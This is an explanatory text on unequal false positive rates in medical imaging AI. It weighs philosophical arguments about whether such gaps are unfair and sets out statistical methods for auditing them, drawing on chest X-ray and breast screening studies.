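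A model can produce unequal false positive rates without knowing which group anyone belongs to. In one of Long's hypothetical examples, the organisers of a caving trip use people's stride length to guess who is over six feet tall and should stay behind. Men and women with the same stride length are equally likely to be too tall. But more men than women are over six feet, and among people who are six feet or shorter, the rule wrongly excludes 50% of the men and 20% of the women.

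Long's main argument concerns who has grounds to complain. A teacher marks the papers of two class sections. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, the numbers are reversed. In both sections, 20% of the Bs the teacher gives are wrong. The teacher therefore wrongly gives a B to two of the 20 A papers in section 1 (10%) and four of the 10 A papers in section 2 (40%). A student in section 2 who wrongly got a B can complain about the mistake. But Long thinks this student has no reason to wish to be in section 1, because the teacher would have given the same paper the same grade there. Long concludes that if nobody has a reason to prefer the other group, the difference in rates is not unfair to anyone.

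He also tries to explain why equal false positive rates seem fair. If the organisers of the caving trip knew who was short enough to come but had too few places, a fair lottery would give each of those people the same chance of exclusion. Equal false positive rates resemble that lottery. But in screening, nobody knows in advance who is healthy, so a clinic cannot use a lottery to distribute false alarms among healthy people.

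Long goes too far in saying that the group with higher prevalence will always have the higher FPR. Suppose the model instead gave 250 people in the 2% group a risk of 80% and everyone else in that group a risk of zero. The scores would still be calibrated, and the 250 would include all 200 sick people and 50 healthy ones. The FPR would then be 0.5%, far below the 9.1% in the 1% group, because the model would separate sick people from healthy ones much better in the 2% group.

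Camp gives a condition under which Long's claim does hold. The proportion of people who are sick must rise with the score and be the same in both groups at each score. The higher-prevalence group's share of the people at each score must also rise with the score. That group then has a higher FPR, higher sensitivity and more flags overall at any threshold that flags some people but not everyone. COMPAS scores fit this pattern, and an auditor can check whether a scan model's scores do.

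Camp also calculated the smallest gaps that a difference in prevalence guarantees under this condition. Either the groups' false positive rates differ by at least a factor equal to the ratio of their healthy shares, or their rates of missed disease differ by at least a factor equal to the ratio of their prevalences. At prevalences of 1% and 2%, the ratio of healthy shares is only 99 to 98, about the ratio of a 5.05% false positive rate to a 5% one. At 80% and 90%, the ratio is 2. In population screening, a difference in prevalence can cause a large gap in false positive rates but does not have to, so an auditor should not assume that it explains a gap.

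### When the flag leads to a diagnosis

Long tests the criterion by imagining that the authorities use COMPAS scores to give money to everyone at high risk of rearrest, instead of keeping them in jail. Equalising false positive rates would then mean raising the threshold for Black defendants. Some of them would get nothing while white defendants at the same risk were paid, even though the rule is meant to protect a disadvantaged group.

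A flag on a scan is like detention for healthy people and like the payment for sick people. Healthy people gain nothing from a biopsy, so a higher FPR is no advantage to a group unless flags decide who gets a scarce appointment. Sick people do benefit from being flagged. In the simple screening model, equalising the rates would leave 101 more sick people in the higher-prevalence group undiagnosed.

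Camp gives a similar example in which a model offers screening to the people at highest risk of a condition. Equalising the share of sick people it misses in each group would give the group with the most disease the least screening relative to its need.

Long accepts different thresholds where the harms differ. If missing a disease is M times as bad as a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile when the risk exceeds 1/(1 + M), which is 5% when M is 19. If false alarms did twice as much harm in one group, perhaps because more of its members stopped attending afterwards, the right threshold for that group would be about 9.5%, whatever the prevalence of the disease.

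### Replies to Long

Long's argument requires a score that is calibrated in every group, and the example with 80% sensitivity and a 5% FPR in both groups shows how an image score can fail this requirement. Suppose tumours and healthy tissue each look the same in both groups, and the model uses only the image. Any threshold will then give both groups the same sensitivity and FPR. Predictive equality holds without any adjustment, but a flagged patient has a 13.9% risk in one group and 24.6% in the other.

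A developer could make the scores comparable across groups by combining them with each group's prevalence. If the clinic then used a single risk threshold, it would flag fainter signs of disease in the group with 2% prevalence, and that group's false positive rate would rise. Long's argument supports the single threshold because people at equal risk would get equal treatment.

It gives much less support to a gap in the raw image scores. Prevalence can create such a gap only if the model picks up a patient's group, or something related to their risk, from the scan. Bernhardt and colleagues' critique suggests this is plausible for age in chest X-rays. If the model picks up neither, the gap must have a cause unrelated to risk, such as a difference between scanners.

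Recorded prevalence can also be wrong. Chouldechova notes that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so some people with no recorded new offence had probably reoffended. If police catch offenders at different rates in different groups, an audit based on these records can mislead. Long similarly notes that a score calibrated to arrests may not be calibrated to crime.

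Unequal access to diagnosis could have the same effect in medicine. Suppose each group has 200 sick people, but doctors diagnose only half of them in one group. Recorded prevalence is then 1% in that group and 2% in the other. If the model flags 80% of the sick and 5% of the healthy in both groups, 80 of its correct flags in the underdiagnosed group will count as false. That group's recorded FPR is 5.8% instead of 5%, and its recorded PPV is 12.3% instead of 24.6%.

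This weakens Long's case, because a score that matches the records would understate the risk in the underdiagnosed group. But the remedy is better follow-up rather than equal false positive rates, because an auditor who equalised the recorded rates might raise the threshold for the group whose disease doctors already overlook.

A third reply is that healthy people have a claim not to bear more false alarms because others in their group are sick. Kleinberg and colleagues write that such people "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". Chouldechova shows that if every high-risk defendant gets a fixed extra penalty, the average extra penalty for people who would not reoffend differs between groups by that penalty multiplied by the FPR gap. The same calculation applies to unnecessary biopsies of healthy people.

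Long would answer that the clinic does not know who is healthy and can only act on each patient's risk. That is a good defence of each decision, but healthy people still bear the burden of false alarms. How much this matters depends on how much their group benefits from screening. In the model with risks of zero and 10%, someone from the 2% group is twice as likely to have a false alarm as someone from the 1% group (18% versus 9%), but also twice as likely to have a disease found. Both groups have nine false alarms for every case found. Healthy people have a much stronger complaint when their group has more false alarms without more disease found.

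Long also allows that false positive rates can matter indirectly. If each false alarm does more harm in a community that already has many, that can justify a higher threshold there. He accepts too that a gap between groups' rates can be a sign of miscalibration, and therefore a reason to examine the model.

### Published defences of error-rate measures

Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that calibration and PPV bear on what to believe about a person, while error rates bear on what to do. Because fairness usually concerns actions, she considers error rates more relevant to it. She treats a disparity in error rates as a reason to suspect biased data or an earlier injustice that the model makes worse, not as unfairness in itself. Her preferred remedy is a more accurate model, and she would let developers use traits such as race and sex to build one.

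The distinction between belief and action is less clear in a clinic, where a doctor recommends a biopsy because of what the scan suggests about the patient's risk. Hellman's measure also differs from predictive equality because it compares the ratio of false positive to false negative rates. A group with rates of 5% and 20% has the same ratio as one with rates of 10% and 40%, although both error rates are twice as high in the second group. Her argument supports investigating a difference in error rates, but not requiring equal false positive rates.

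Loi and Heitz (2022) argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that the right criterion depends on how people use the score. They define unfairness as a kind of discrimination that leaves one group worse off, and they compare two invented cases.

In one example, men and women use a film recommender that is supposed to show how likely they are to enjoy each film. The scores are accurate for women but not for men, so men choose worse films. Equal error rates would not solve this, because men could still lose more from the same number of mistakes. Their mistaken choices might be films they had a 10% chance of enjoying, while women's might be films they had a 40% chance of enjoying.

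In the other case, a judge uses a risk score to decide who gets parole. Loi and Heitz count only one harm, keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. If men and women who would not have reoffended are kept in prison at the same rate, neither group is worse off by their measure, even though a "high risk" label means different things for the two groups.

Screening has features of both cases. A woman who uses her score to decide whether to have a biopsy is like the film viewer and needs a score that means what it appears to mean. A healthy person whom the clinic recalls automatically is more like the prisoner. But in the parole example, a mistaken release does not harm the prisoner, whereas a missed cancer harms the patient. The example therefore supports equal false positive rates as the sole criterion only where a flag is purely a penalty, as in the hypothetical tuberculosis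 check for visa applicants.

### Which argument applies to a screening programme

Long's argument is strongest when a clinic has checked that its scores match the real risk in every group, uses one risk threshold for everyone, and follows up equally well with patients in every group. If the group with more disease then has more false alarms and more disease found, raising its threshold to equalise false positive rates would harm its sick members. The clinic can still reduce the burden on healthy patients by improving the model or having radiologists review the flags.

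His argument does little to justify an FPR gap between groups with the same prevalence, or a higher FPR in the group with less disease. Suppose two groups both have a prevalence of 1% and a sensitivity of 80%, but their false positive rates are 5% and 7%. By Chouldechova's identity, their PPVs are 13.9% and 10.3%. People in the second group face more false alarms, and each flag is less likely to be right, but no larger share of their cancers is found.

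## Measuring false positive rates in each group

A gap in false positive rates between two groups, such as 5% against 7%, can come from the model or from how the rates were measured. Before calculating the rates, an auditor has to decide who qualifies as healthy, what to count, which groups to compare and which threshold to use. Any of these decisions can create or hide a gap.

### Who counts as healthy

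An audit needs a reference standard, which is the biopsy, follow-up or expert reading used to determine whether a person had the disease. For most women with a normal mammogram, that standard is follow-up. In *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, Waugh, Evans and colleagues (2023) counted cancers that appeared between screening rounds and those found at the next round, two years later.

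If follow-up is too short, women with missed cancers count as healthy. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes 18 cancers found after a normal screening result, at a median of 239 days. An audit that stopped at six months would have put at least half of these women in the healthy group. Very long follow-up wrongly removes women from the healthy group if their cancer began after the scan. Follow-up also works only for women who keep attending, so it is a less reliable standard in a group whose members drop out more often.

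In breast screening, these errors barely change the FPR. Norway has about 1.8 interval cancers (those that appear between screening rounds) per 1,000 examinations, according to *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026). Counting all of those women as healthy would change the FPR by less than 0.2 percentage points.

The false positive rate (FPR) depends on whether benign findings count as abnormal. Martiniussen and colleagues reviewed 120 examinations that two models had both placed in the top 5% for risk, although no cancer appeared within six years. In about 70% of them, the models had marked only calcifications, which are small mineral deposits. These are false positives for a cancer detector, but some may be correct for a model meant to flag anything abnormal. If benign calcifications are more common in one age group,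 this choice alone can change the gap in FPR between age groups. Their Norwegian sample also contained only examinations that both radiologists had originally passed as normal. An FPR has to include women whom radiologists recalled and then cleared, because they were healthy too.

The software-extracted labels in large chest X-ray collections are less reliable. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, treated a finding as absent if the report ruled it out or did not mention it, and left out images with an uncertain label. But a radiologist who is checking the position of a tube may not mention an old fracture. If a model then correctly flags the fracture, the result counts as a false positive.

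The effect of such errors is easy to calculate. Let m be the share of a group's "healthy" labels that belong to sick people, and let s be the share of those mislabelled people whom the model flags. Then

recorded FPR = (1 − m) × true FPR + m × s

Suppose the true FPR is 5% in two groups, and the model flags 80% of the abnormal scans mislabelled as healthy (s = 80%). If 2% of the healthy labels are wrong in group a and 6% in group b, the recorded rates are 6.5% and 9.5%, a three-point gap even though the true rates are equal. If the true FPR in group a is instead 8%, its recorded rate is 9.4%, almost the same as group b's, which hides the real gap. Bernhardt and colleagues warned that a model can learn to copy labelling errors. In that case s is low, and the errors have little effect on the recorded FPR.

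In practice, label error rates can be much higher than 6%. For *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), a radiologist read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the software had labelled "No Finding" and agreed with only 64.1% of the labels. If 35.9% of labels were wrong, a model with a true FPR of 5% that flagged 80% of the mislabelled patients would have a recorded FPR of 32%. The labels were least accurate for patients over 80 and most accurate for those aged 18 to 40. The check found no significant difference by sex or ethnicity, but with about 400 reports per ethnic group it could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points. The radiologist saw only the reports, so any mistakes in the reports themselves would be additional. An auditor can estimate m and s by having experts re-read a random sample of "healthy" images from each group, both flagged and unflagged.

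Labels that another model produced can mislead in a different way, by making a trivial gap between groups statistically significant. *False Confidence* (Juni, Feragen and Parikh, 2026) tested a model that outlines the bones and discs of the neck on MRI scans. It compared the model's outlines on 76 scans with outlines that radiologists had checked, and then with a second model's outlines. None of 63 tests against the checked outlines found a significant difference by sex, race or age. When the second model's outlines were used instead, 11 did, all of them for age, although the age gap had shrunk from 2.7 points of overlap to 0.6. The two models had learned partly from the same expert labels and made similar mistakes, so scores varied only about a quarter as much within each group, and the smaller gap became significant. Juni and colleagues advise stating where the labels came from and reporting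 the size of a gap as well as its significance. They measured overlap rather than false positives, but the advice applies to both.

### What to count

An audit can count people, images or voxels, and the same model can have a different FPR for each. Suppose every healthy person has four images and the model flags 5% of the images. The share of people with at least one flagged image is 5% if the model flags all four images of the same people, and 20% if every flagged image belongs to a different person. People with more images have more chances to be flagged, so two groups can have the same rate per image but different rates per person.

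Voxel rates are even harder to interpret. Suppose a healthy brain scan contains a million voxels and a detector marks 1% of them on average. It might mark 10,000 voxels in every scan, so that every healthy person has a false mark, or the whole brain in one scan out of 100, so that only 1% do. Body size also affects the voxel rate. Juni and colleagues found that men's vertebrae and discs were 23% to 24% larger than women's. A false mark of a given size is a smaller share of a larger structure, so men would have a lower voxel FPR even if the model made the same marks in everyone.

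The best unit for counting false positives is the one the clinic acts on. In breast screening, a woman gets one recall letter however many of her X-ray views the model flags, so an audit should count women or examinations. To turn voxel results into a rate per person, an auditor needs the clinic's rule for when a scan with marked voxels goes to a radiologist.

Keeping only one image per patient avoids counting people several times. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) did this with MIMIC-CXR in *meval*, a software toolbox for comparing a model's performance between groups. For each patient, they chose an image with the most disease labels. This affects the FPR because a patient who was ill on one visit and well on another no longer contributes a healthy image.

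### Which groups to compare

A model can satisfy a fairness criterion when patients are grouped one way and fail it when they are grouped another way (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis*).

| FPR | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 3% | 7% | 5% |
| 50 and over | 7% | 3% | 5% |
| All ages | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The false positive rates are equal by sex and by age, yet young men get more than twice as many false alarms as young women. This difference appears only when the rates are compared by sex and age together.

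Two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups combine to make 40 groups, many of them tiny. Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox lets the user set a minimum group size and limit how many attributes are combined. To reduce the number of tests, it compares each group with the people who differ from it in every attribute, so it would test young women against older men. Both have an FPR of 3% in the table above, so the test would find no difference. Comparing young women with everyone else, whose FPR is 5.7%, would work better here. A minimum size also excludes small groups, which are often the ones an audit is meant to protect. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) make this objection in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*. An auditor can instead publish a small group's rate with its wide margin of error.

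Some comparisons also need to be made within age bands because the groups differ in age. In the American chest X-ray data that Lotfinia and colleagues used, patients aged 60 or over contributed 81% of the images of people on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people, but 28% of the images of people on Medicaid. Within each hospital, the median FPR gap between insurance groups was 8.9 points, and chance would have produced a gap of 2.0. Within age bands, the gap was 6.3 points and chance would have produced 5.4, so most of the apparent insurance effect was an age effect. Comparisons by race have the same problem if one ethnic group is older than another.

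Differences between hospitals can cause the same confusion. All 552 Hispanic patients in the combined test data came from one of the two hospitals that recorded race, so comparing them with other groups would partly compare hospitals. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Evaluation of AI Algorithmic Biases in Radiology* (2025) lists missing demographic data and inconsistent definitions of demographic categories among the obstacles to such audits.

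Auditors should choose the groups before they see the results. If a model has the same false positive rate in every group and an auditor runs 20 independent tests, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05. Sutariya and Petersen use the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest of 20 p-values to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on. The correction works only if the auditor counts every test, including any left out of the report because the group looked uninteresting.

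### Fixing the threshold first

The gap between groups depends on the threshold, so a threshold chosen on the test data may be one where the gap happens to be small. To avoid this, evaluators of a system already in use should apply the clinic's threshold and state the software version, because an update can change the scores. For a model in development, they should choose the threshold on separate data. Lotfinia and colleagues chose each threshold so that the model found 80% of the diseased images in a validation set, then applied it unchanged to every group in the test set.

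A threshold defined as a percentile is risky in an FPR audit because it shifts with the mix of patients. Martiniussen and colleagues defined a high score as one in the top 5% of their own examinations, which suited a study of what high-scoring images look like. In an audit, if more high-scoring older women joined the data, such a threshold would rise and the FPR of younger women would fall, even though the model had not changed. Auditors can still report the gap at other thresholds, as long as they label those results exploratory.

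### How many people an audit needs

With 1,000 healthy people in each group and a false positive rate near 5%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between groups is about two percentage points. If the measured gap is two points, the true gap could therefore be anywhere from about zero to four.

To plan an audit, the usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of a given size if it exists. For true rates p₁ and p₂ and a significance level of 5%, the number of healthy people needed in each group is approximately

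n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Telling 5% from 7% takes about 2,200 healthy people per group. With only 1,000, the audit would miss this gap about half the time.

Sensitivity is much harder to estimate precisely than the FPR. The table is for a hypothetical 10,000 people screened in each group, of whom 1% have cancer, with an FPR of 5% and a sensitivity of 80%.

| Rate | People it depends on, per group | Margin of error on the difference |
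|---|---|---|
| FPR | 9,900 healthy | ±0.6 points |
| Sensitivity | 100 with cancer | ±11 points |

Matching the two-point margin for sensitivity would take about 3,100 cancers per group, which means screening about 310,000 people. Auditors can reduce the number screened by adding cancer cases from other years or hospitals, because sensitivity depends only on people with the disease. The extra cases need to resemble the programme's usual ones.

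The false positive rate is easier to audit than sensitivity because healthy people are plentiful, but that has no bearing on how much a false alarm matters. An audit of this size would probably not detect a ten-point gap in sensitivity, so an auditor who reports only the false positive rate could call a model with that gap fair.

To support a claim that two groups have equal false positive rates, an auditor has to set the largest acceptable gap in advance and show that the true gap is smaller. Failing to find a statistically significant gap is not evidence that the rates are equal. If both true rates are 5% and the limit is two percentage points, the auditor needs about 2,000 healthy people per group for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is within the limit. With a limit of one percentage point, the auditor needs about 8,100 per group.

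Minority groups are often far smaller than this. In *Unbiasing Fairness Evaluation of Radiology AI Model*, Liang, Chao and colleagues (2025) tested models that detect cardiovascular disease on chest CT scans, using more than 12,000 scans of white patients and 371 of Black patients. One model was correct on 85.1% of scans of white patients and 82.5% of scans of Black patients, a significant difference under a conventional test. They then drew 10,000 random samples of 371 scans from the white patients to see how much accuracy varied in a group that small. Compared with this variation, the gap was no longer significant (p = 0.076), but a seven-point gap in a second model was still significant. Even this test may have been too lenient, because it sampled scans rather than patients, and the collection has about four scans per person.

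### Gaps that arise by chance

Audits with several groups often report the difference between the highest and lowest FPR. This gap cannot be negative, so random error pushes its expected value above zero even when every group has the same true FPR. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, when that true FPR is 5%.

| Healthy people per group | 2 groups | 4 groups | 10 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
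| 100 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

An audit of ten groups of 100 people would typically find a gap of nearly seven percentage points between the highest and lowest false positive rates, even if the model had the same true rate in every group. It would also make disparities by race look larger than disparities by sex simply because race has more categories.

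Lum and colleagues showed that the common summary measures all have this upward bias. They propose using the variance between groups instead of the gap. On average, the observed variance equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance of the group rates, so an auditor can subtract the average sampling variance to estimate the true variance. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing the data at random, does not remove the bias. Each redrawn dataset adds its own noise, and the resulting intervals often miss the true value. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract a second term for that noise. In a standard income dataset, the uncorrected measures showed significant differences between groups, but the corrected one did not.

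Lotfinia and colleagues kept the largest-minus-smallest gap but compared it with what chance would produce:

1. Calculate each group's FPR in the test data, and the gap between the highest and lowest.
2. Draw the same number of patients at random with replacement, keeping all of a patient's images together, and recalculate each group's FPR. Do this 1,000 times.
3. In each draw, subtract the group's original FPR from its new one. This removes any real difference between the groups and leaves only noise.
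4. Take the gap between the largest and smallest of these remainders. The p-value is roughly the share of draws in which this gap is at least as large as the observed one.

Sampling by patient rather than by image is essential because images of the same person resemble each other. If a model wrongly flags a healthy patient's old scar once, it will probably flag it again on the next X-ray. Ten X-rays of one patient therefore provide much less information than one X-ray from each of ten patients.

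Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the race labels among patients 100 times, so that any remaining difference between the groups was due to chance. They tested models for 13 chest X-ray findings, built on two image-analysis networks. With the labels shuffled, a sound test should give a p-value below 0.05 about 5% of the time.

| Measure | p below 0.05, images counted as independent | p below 0.05, patients resampled |
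|---|---|---|
| FPR | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| Sensitivity | 20.7% | 6.5% |
| AUROC | 13.3% | 6.2% |

An auditor who counted images would thus have found a "significant" racial gap in false positive rates in half of the tests, even though no gap existed. In the unshuffled data, resampling patients instead of images made the typical chance gap in FPR 2.1 times as large. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the images provided only about as much information as a quarter as many independent images would have. The sample sizes given above therefore refer to people, not images.

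Most differences between groups remained significant after the correction. Of 1,404 differences in the unshuffled data, 1,036 were significant when the researchers counted images and 911 when they resampled patients. The racial gap in FPR remained significant for most models at one hospital and nearly half at the other. But the corrected test can miss differences. When the researchers gave the smallest group's scores random noise as large as the scores' normal spread, the test detected a difference in FPR only 32.5% of the time.

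### What an audit report should state

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu et al., 2025) sets out the main reporting standard for studies of diagnostic AI. Its checklist covers most of what an audit of false positive rates needs, including the reference standard, the threshold and the precision of the results. However, it requires details of a fairness assessment only "if undertaken", so a study can comply without comparing any groups.

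The checklist also includes a cross-tabulation of the model's results against the reference standard, and a fairness audit needs one for every group. Liang and colleagues' paper shows why the labelling of these tables matters. If its table of counts for the better model is correct, the FPR was 10.4% for white patients and 16.7% for Black patients. But those counts do not match the precision and recall the paper reports for the same model. If the precision and recall are correct, the rates were 8.4% for white patients and 5.2% for Black patients, so white patients had the higher rate.

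A report on false positive rates by group should state:

- the reference standard, who or what produced the labels, the length of follow-up in each group, and the treatment of benign, uncertain and unmentioned findings
- the unit of counting, with the number of people and images in each group
- the definitions of the groups, the number of people with missing data, and whether the auditor chose the groups in advance
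- the threshold, where it came from and the software version
- the four counts for each group: flagged and unflagged, with and without the disease
- the FPR and sensitivity of each group with 95% confidence intervals that allow for repeated images of the same person
- the size of each gap, the gap expected by chance, the number of tests and the smallest gap that the audit could reliably have detected

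## Finding the cause of a gap in models trained on labelled disease

A model can have a higher false positive rate in one group because it is worse at telling sick people from healthy people in that group. The rate can also be higher because the model gives everyone in that group higher scores, so more of its healthy members cross the threshold, even though the model separates sick from healthy equally well in both groups. Fixing poor separation requires a better model, whereas a new threshold can correct a shift in scores. Both problems can produce the same false positive rate, so an auditor needs other measurements to tell them apart.

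### Shifted scores and poorer separation

Suppose healthy people's scores in group A follow a bell curve centred on 0 and sick people's scores follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. At a threshold of 1.645, the model flags 5% of the healthy and 64% of the sick. For curves of this shape, the AUROC depends only on the distance d between the two centres:

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve (centre 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below x. In group A, d is 2 and the AUROC is 0.92. The table compares group A with three possible versions of group B at the same threshold.

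| | Healthy centre | Sick centre | AUROC | FPR | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 2 | 0.92 | 5.0% | 64% |
| Group B, all scores higher | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.92 | 8.9% | 74% |
| Group B, only sick people's scores lower | 0 | 1.5 | 0.86 | 5.0% | 44% |
| Group B, only healthy people's scores higher | 0.3 | 2 | 0.89 | 8.9% | 64% |

If all of group B's scores are 0.3 higher, its members get more false alarms but fewer missed diagnoses. The model still ranks sick people above healthy people as well in group B as in group A. If only the sick people in group B have lower scores, predictive equality holds exactly, yet the model misses 56% of the sick in group B and 36% in group A. If only the healthy people in group B have higher scores, the group gets more false alarms without any extra detection.

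An auditor who has only a group's two rates can estimate d by reversing the calculation:

d = Φ⁻¹(sensitivity) + Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR)

If two groups have different rates but about the same d, a shift in scores can explain the difference. Real scores rarely follow perfect bell curves, so this is a rough check.

### Race gaps in 117 chest X-ray models

Lotfinia and colleagues tested which pattern occurs in practice. They used nine publicly available encoders, neural networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. For each encoder and each of 13 findings, they fitted a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns those numbers into a score, giving 117 models. Each model had one threshold for all patients, set to give 80% sensitivity on the validation data. None of the 13 labels was "No Finding", so a false positive here is a false flag.

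Only two of the collections record race: MIMIC-CXR, from a hospital in Boston, and CheXpert, from Stanford. The researchers tested each separately, resampling patients rather than images.

| Gap between highest and lowest race group | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant gap in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant gap in sensitivity | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
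| Models with a significant gap in FPR | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median FPR gap | 11.8 points | 5.9 points |
| Median FPR gap expected by chance | 3.8 points | 2.9 points |

In MIMIC-CXR, the typical model raised about 12 more false flags per 100 images without the finding in one race group than in another.

Groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed disease, as would happen if their scores were shifted. In MIMIC-CXR, the same group had both the lowest FPR and the lowest sensitivity in 60 models, about twice the 29 expected by chance. The tendency was weaker in CheXpert, where this happened in 48 models, compared with 39 expected by chance. Hispanic patients had the lowest FPR in 89 of the MIMIC-CXR models, and white patients had the highest in 75.

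The pattern is clearest among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40. Hispanic patients had a median FPR of 13% and a median sensitivity of 50%, compared with 28% and 70% for white patients. The formula above gives a d of 1.13 for Hispanic patients and 1.11 for white patients, so a shift of about half a standard deviation would account for nearly all of the difference between the groups.

The choice of encoder made little difference to this pattern. The team trained 22 more encoders on MIMIC-CXR images and added one with random weights, which had never learned from any image. Together these produced another 299 models, and none had a significant race gap in AUROC at either hospital. The FPR gap, averaged over the two hospitals, was as follows:

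| Encoder | Models with a significant FPR gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the usual mix of patients | 146 of 156 | 8.9 points |
| Trained on equal numbers from each race category | 75 of 78 | 9.6 points |
| Random weights | 13 of 13 | 9.3 points |

Balancing the encoder's training images by race did not remove the gap. In 78 paired comparisons over all patients, balancing changed the gap significantly in only 15, increasing it in seven and reducing it in eight. The training data could still contribute to the gap, because the researchers balanced only the encoder's images and fitted the formula that produces the scores to the ordinary, unbalanced collection.

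Results for other patient characteristics varied:

- **Sex.** FPR gaps were significant in 93 models in MIMIC-CXR and 55 in CheXpert, but in none of the 54 models tested on the NIH collection. The AUROC differed significantly only in PadChest, a Spanish collection, and there mainly for an enlarged heart.
- **Age.** Within hospitals, the FPR differed significantly in 116 of the 117 models and the AUROC in 64. The models often ranked some age groups less well, which a new threshold cannot correct.
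- **Insurance.** Comparing patients of similar age at the same hospital reduced the number of models with a significant gap from 116 to 18 for FPR and from 59 to 0 for AUROC.

### How strong the evidence for a shift is

The AUROC tests were not precise enough to show that the groups' AUROCs are equal. In MIMIC-CXR, the median observed race gap in AUROC was 0.060, but a gap typically had to exceed 0.082 to be significant, even before correction for the number of tests. In the worked model, lowering sick people's scores by half a standard deviation reduced AUROC by 0.066 and sensitivity by 20 points. The tests could easily have missed an AUROC loss of that size.

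FPR estimates are also more precise, which is probably part of the reason 107 FPR gaps were significant and no gaps in the other two measures were. If the scores had shifted, sensitivity should have differed between groups too. The order of the groups suggests it did, but no individual test confirmed this.

Lotfinia and colleagues did not test whether new thresholds would remove the gaps. They also left the encoders unchanged when fitting the disease models, whereas developers often retrain the whole network. Two of the public encoders were trained on images that were also in the test data, but the FPR gap within hospitals was still significant in 89 of the 91 models that remained after excluding them.

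Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, had already found similar AUROCs but different error rates across patient groups in a single type of network. Sutariya and Petersen found the same in one MIMIC-CXR model for the "No Finding" label, where the groups differed in how often the model missed disease. Lotfinia and colleagues also re-analysed results from nine published studies covering six kinds of medical imaging. Of 49 gaps in sensitivity or FPR between patient groups, 36 were significant, compared with at most one of 34 gaps in AUROC.

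### Whether prevalence can explain a shift

As Bernhardt and colleagues argued, a model can learn to score a group with less disease as healthier. In the bell-curve model, a score that fully adjusted for prevalence would shift by

shift = ln(odds ratio)/d

where the odds ratio is one group's odds of disease divided by the other's, and ln is the natural logarithm. With d = 2, a shift of 0.3 corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.8, as between prevalences of 1% and 1.8%.

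Glocker and colleagues published enough figures to try this on pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. Their threshold gave an FPR of 20% over all patients. These are the CheXpert results for two of the groups:

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Images with effusion | 41% | 33% |
| FPR | 21% | 16% |
| Sensitivity | 77% | 71% |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Estimated d | 1.55 | 1.55 |

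The rates imply that Black patients' scores were about 0.19 lower. The odds ratio is 1.4, so full adjustment for prevalence would lower them by 0.22. In MIMIC-CXR, 27% of white patients' images and 16% of Black patients' showed effusion. Full adjustment there would lower Black patients' scores by 0.38, but the rates imply a drop of only 0.19 to 0.26. The difference in prevalence is large enough to explain both gaps, although this does not prove that it caused them.

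The team also resampled the test sets so that the race groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease prevalence. This nearly removed the gap for "No Finding". In MIMIC-CXR, the share of sick patients the model called healthy went from 25% to 21% for Black patients and from 19% to 20% for white patients. But the effusion gap remained, with an FPR of 16% for Black patients and 22% for white patients. On the resampled CheXpert data, the AUROC for effusion was also slightly lower for Black patients (0.85 against 0.87), so the model may have been worse at telling which of them had an effusion.

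Resampling a test set does not change what the model learned in training. The false positive rate for effusion is calculated only from people without effusion, so adding or removing people with effusion does not change it. A gap that remains after resampling could come from a difference in prevalence that the model learned.

Glocker and colleagues also tested each model on the other model's collection. Each collection's gaps stayed much the same with either model, which they took as a sign that the make-up of the test sets, rather than bias in the models, caused the gaps. This is weak evidence, because Black patients were younger and had fewer effusions in both collections, so both models could have learned the same association.

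### Hospital, X-ray view and age

When Lotfinia and colleagues combined all their chest X-ray data, the median race gap in FPR rose to 21 points, and 40 of the 117 models had a significant race gap in AUROC, although none had one within either hospital. In the combined data, one model for collapsed lung falsely flagged 34% of Asian patients' images and 11% of Hispanic patients' images.

Differences between the hospitals could account for part of this, because all the Hispanic patients came from MIMIC-CXR and 77% of the Asian patients came from CheXpert. Suppose a model's FPR were 20% at the MIMIC-CXR hospital and 40% at the CheXpert hospital for patients of every race. The combined rates would then be 20% for Hispanic patients and about 35% for Asian patients, even though race made no difference at either hospital.

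Moving a model to another hospital can also create a gap. Yang and colleagues trained a "No Finding" model on CheXpert that misclassified almost the same share of sick men and sick women as healthy. On MIMIC-CXR, that share was 3.2 percentage points higher for women, because the model's performance had worsened much more for women than for men.

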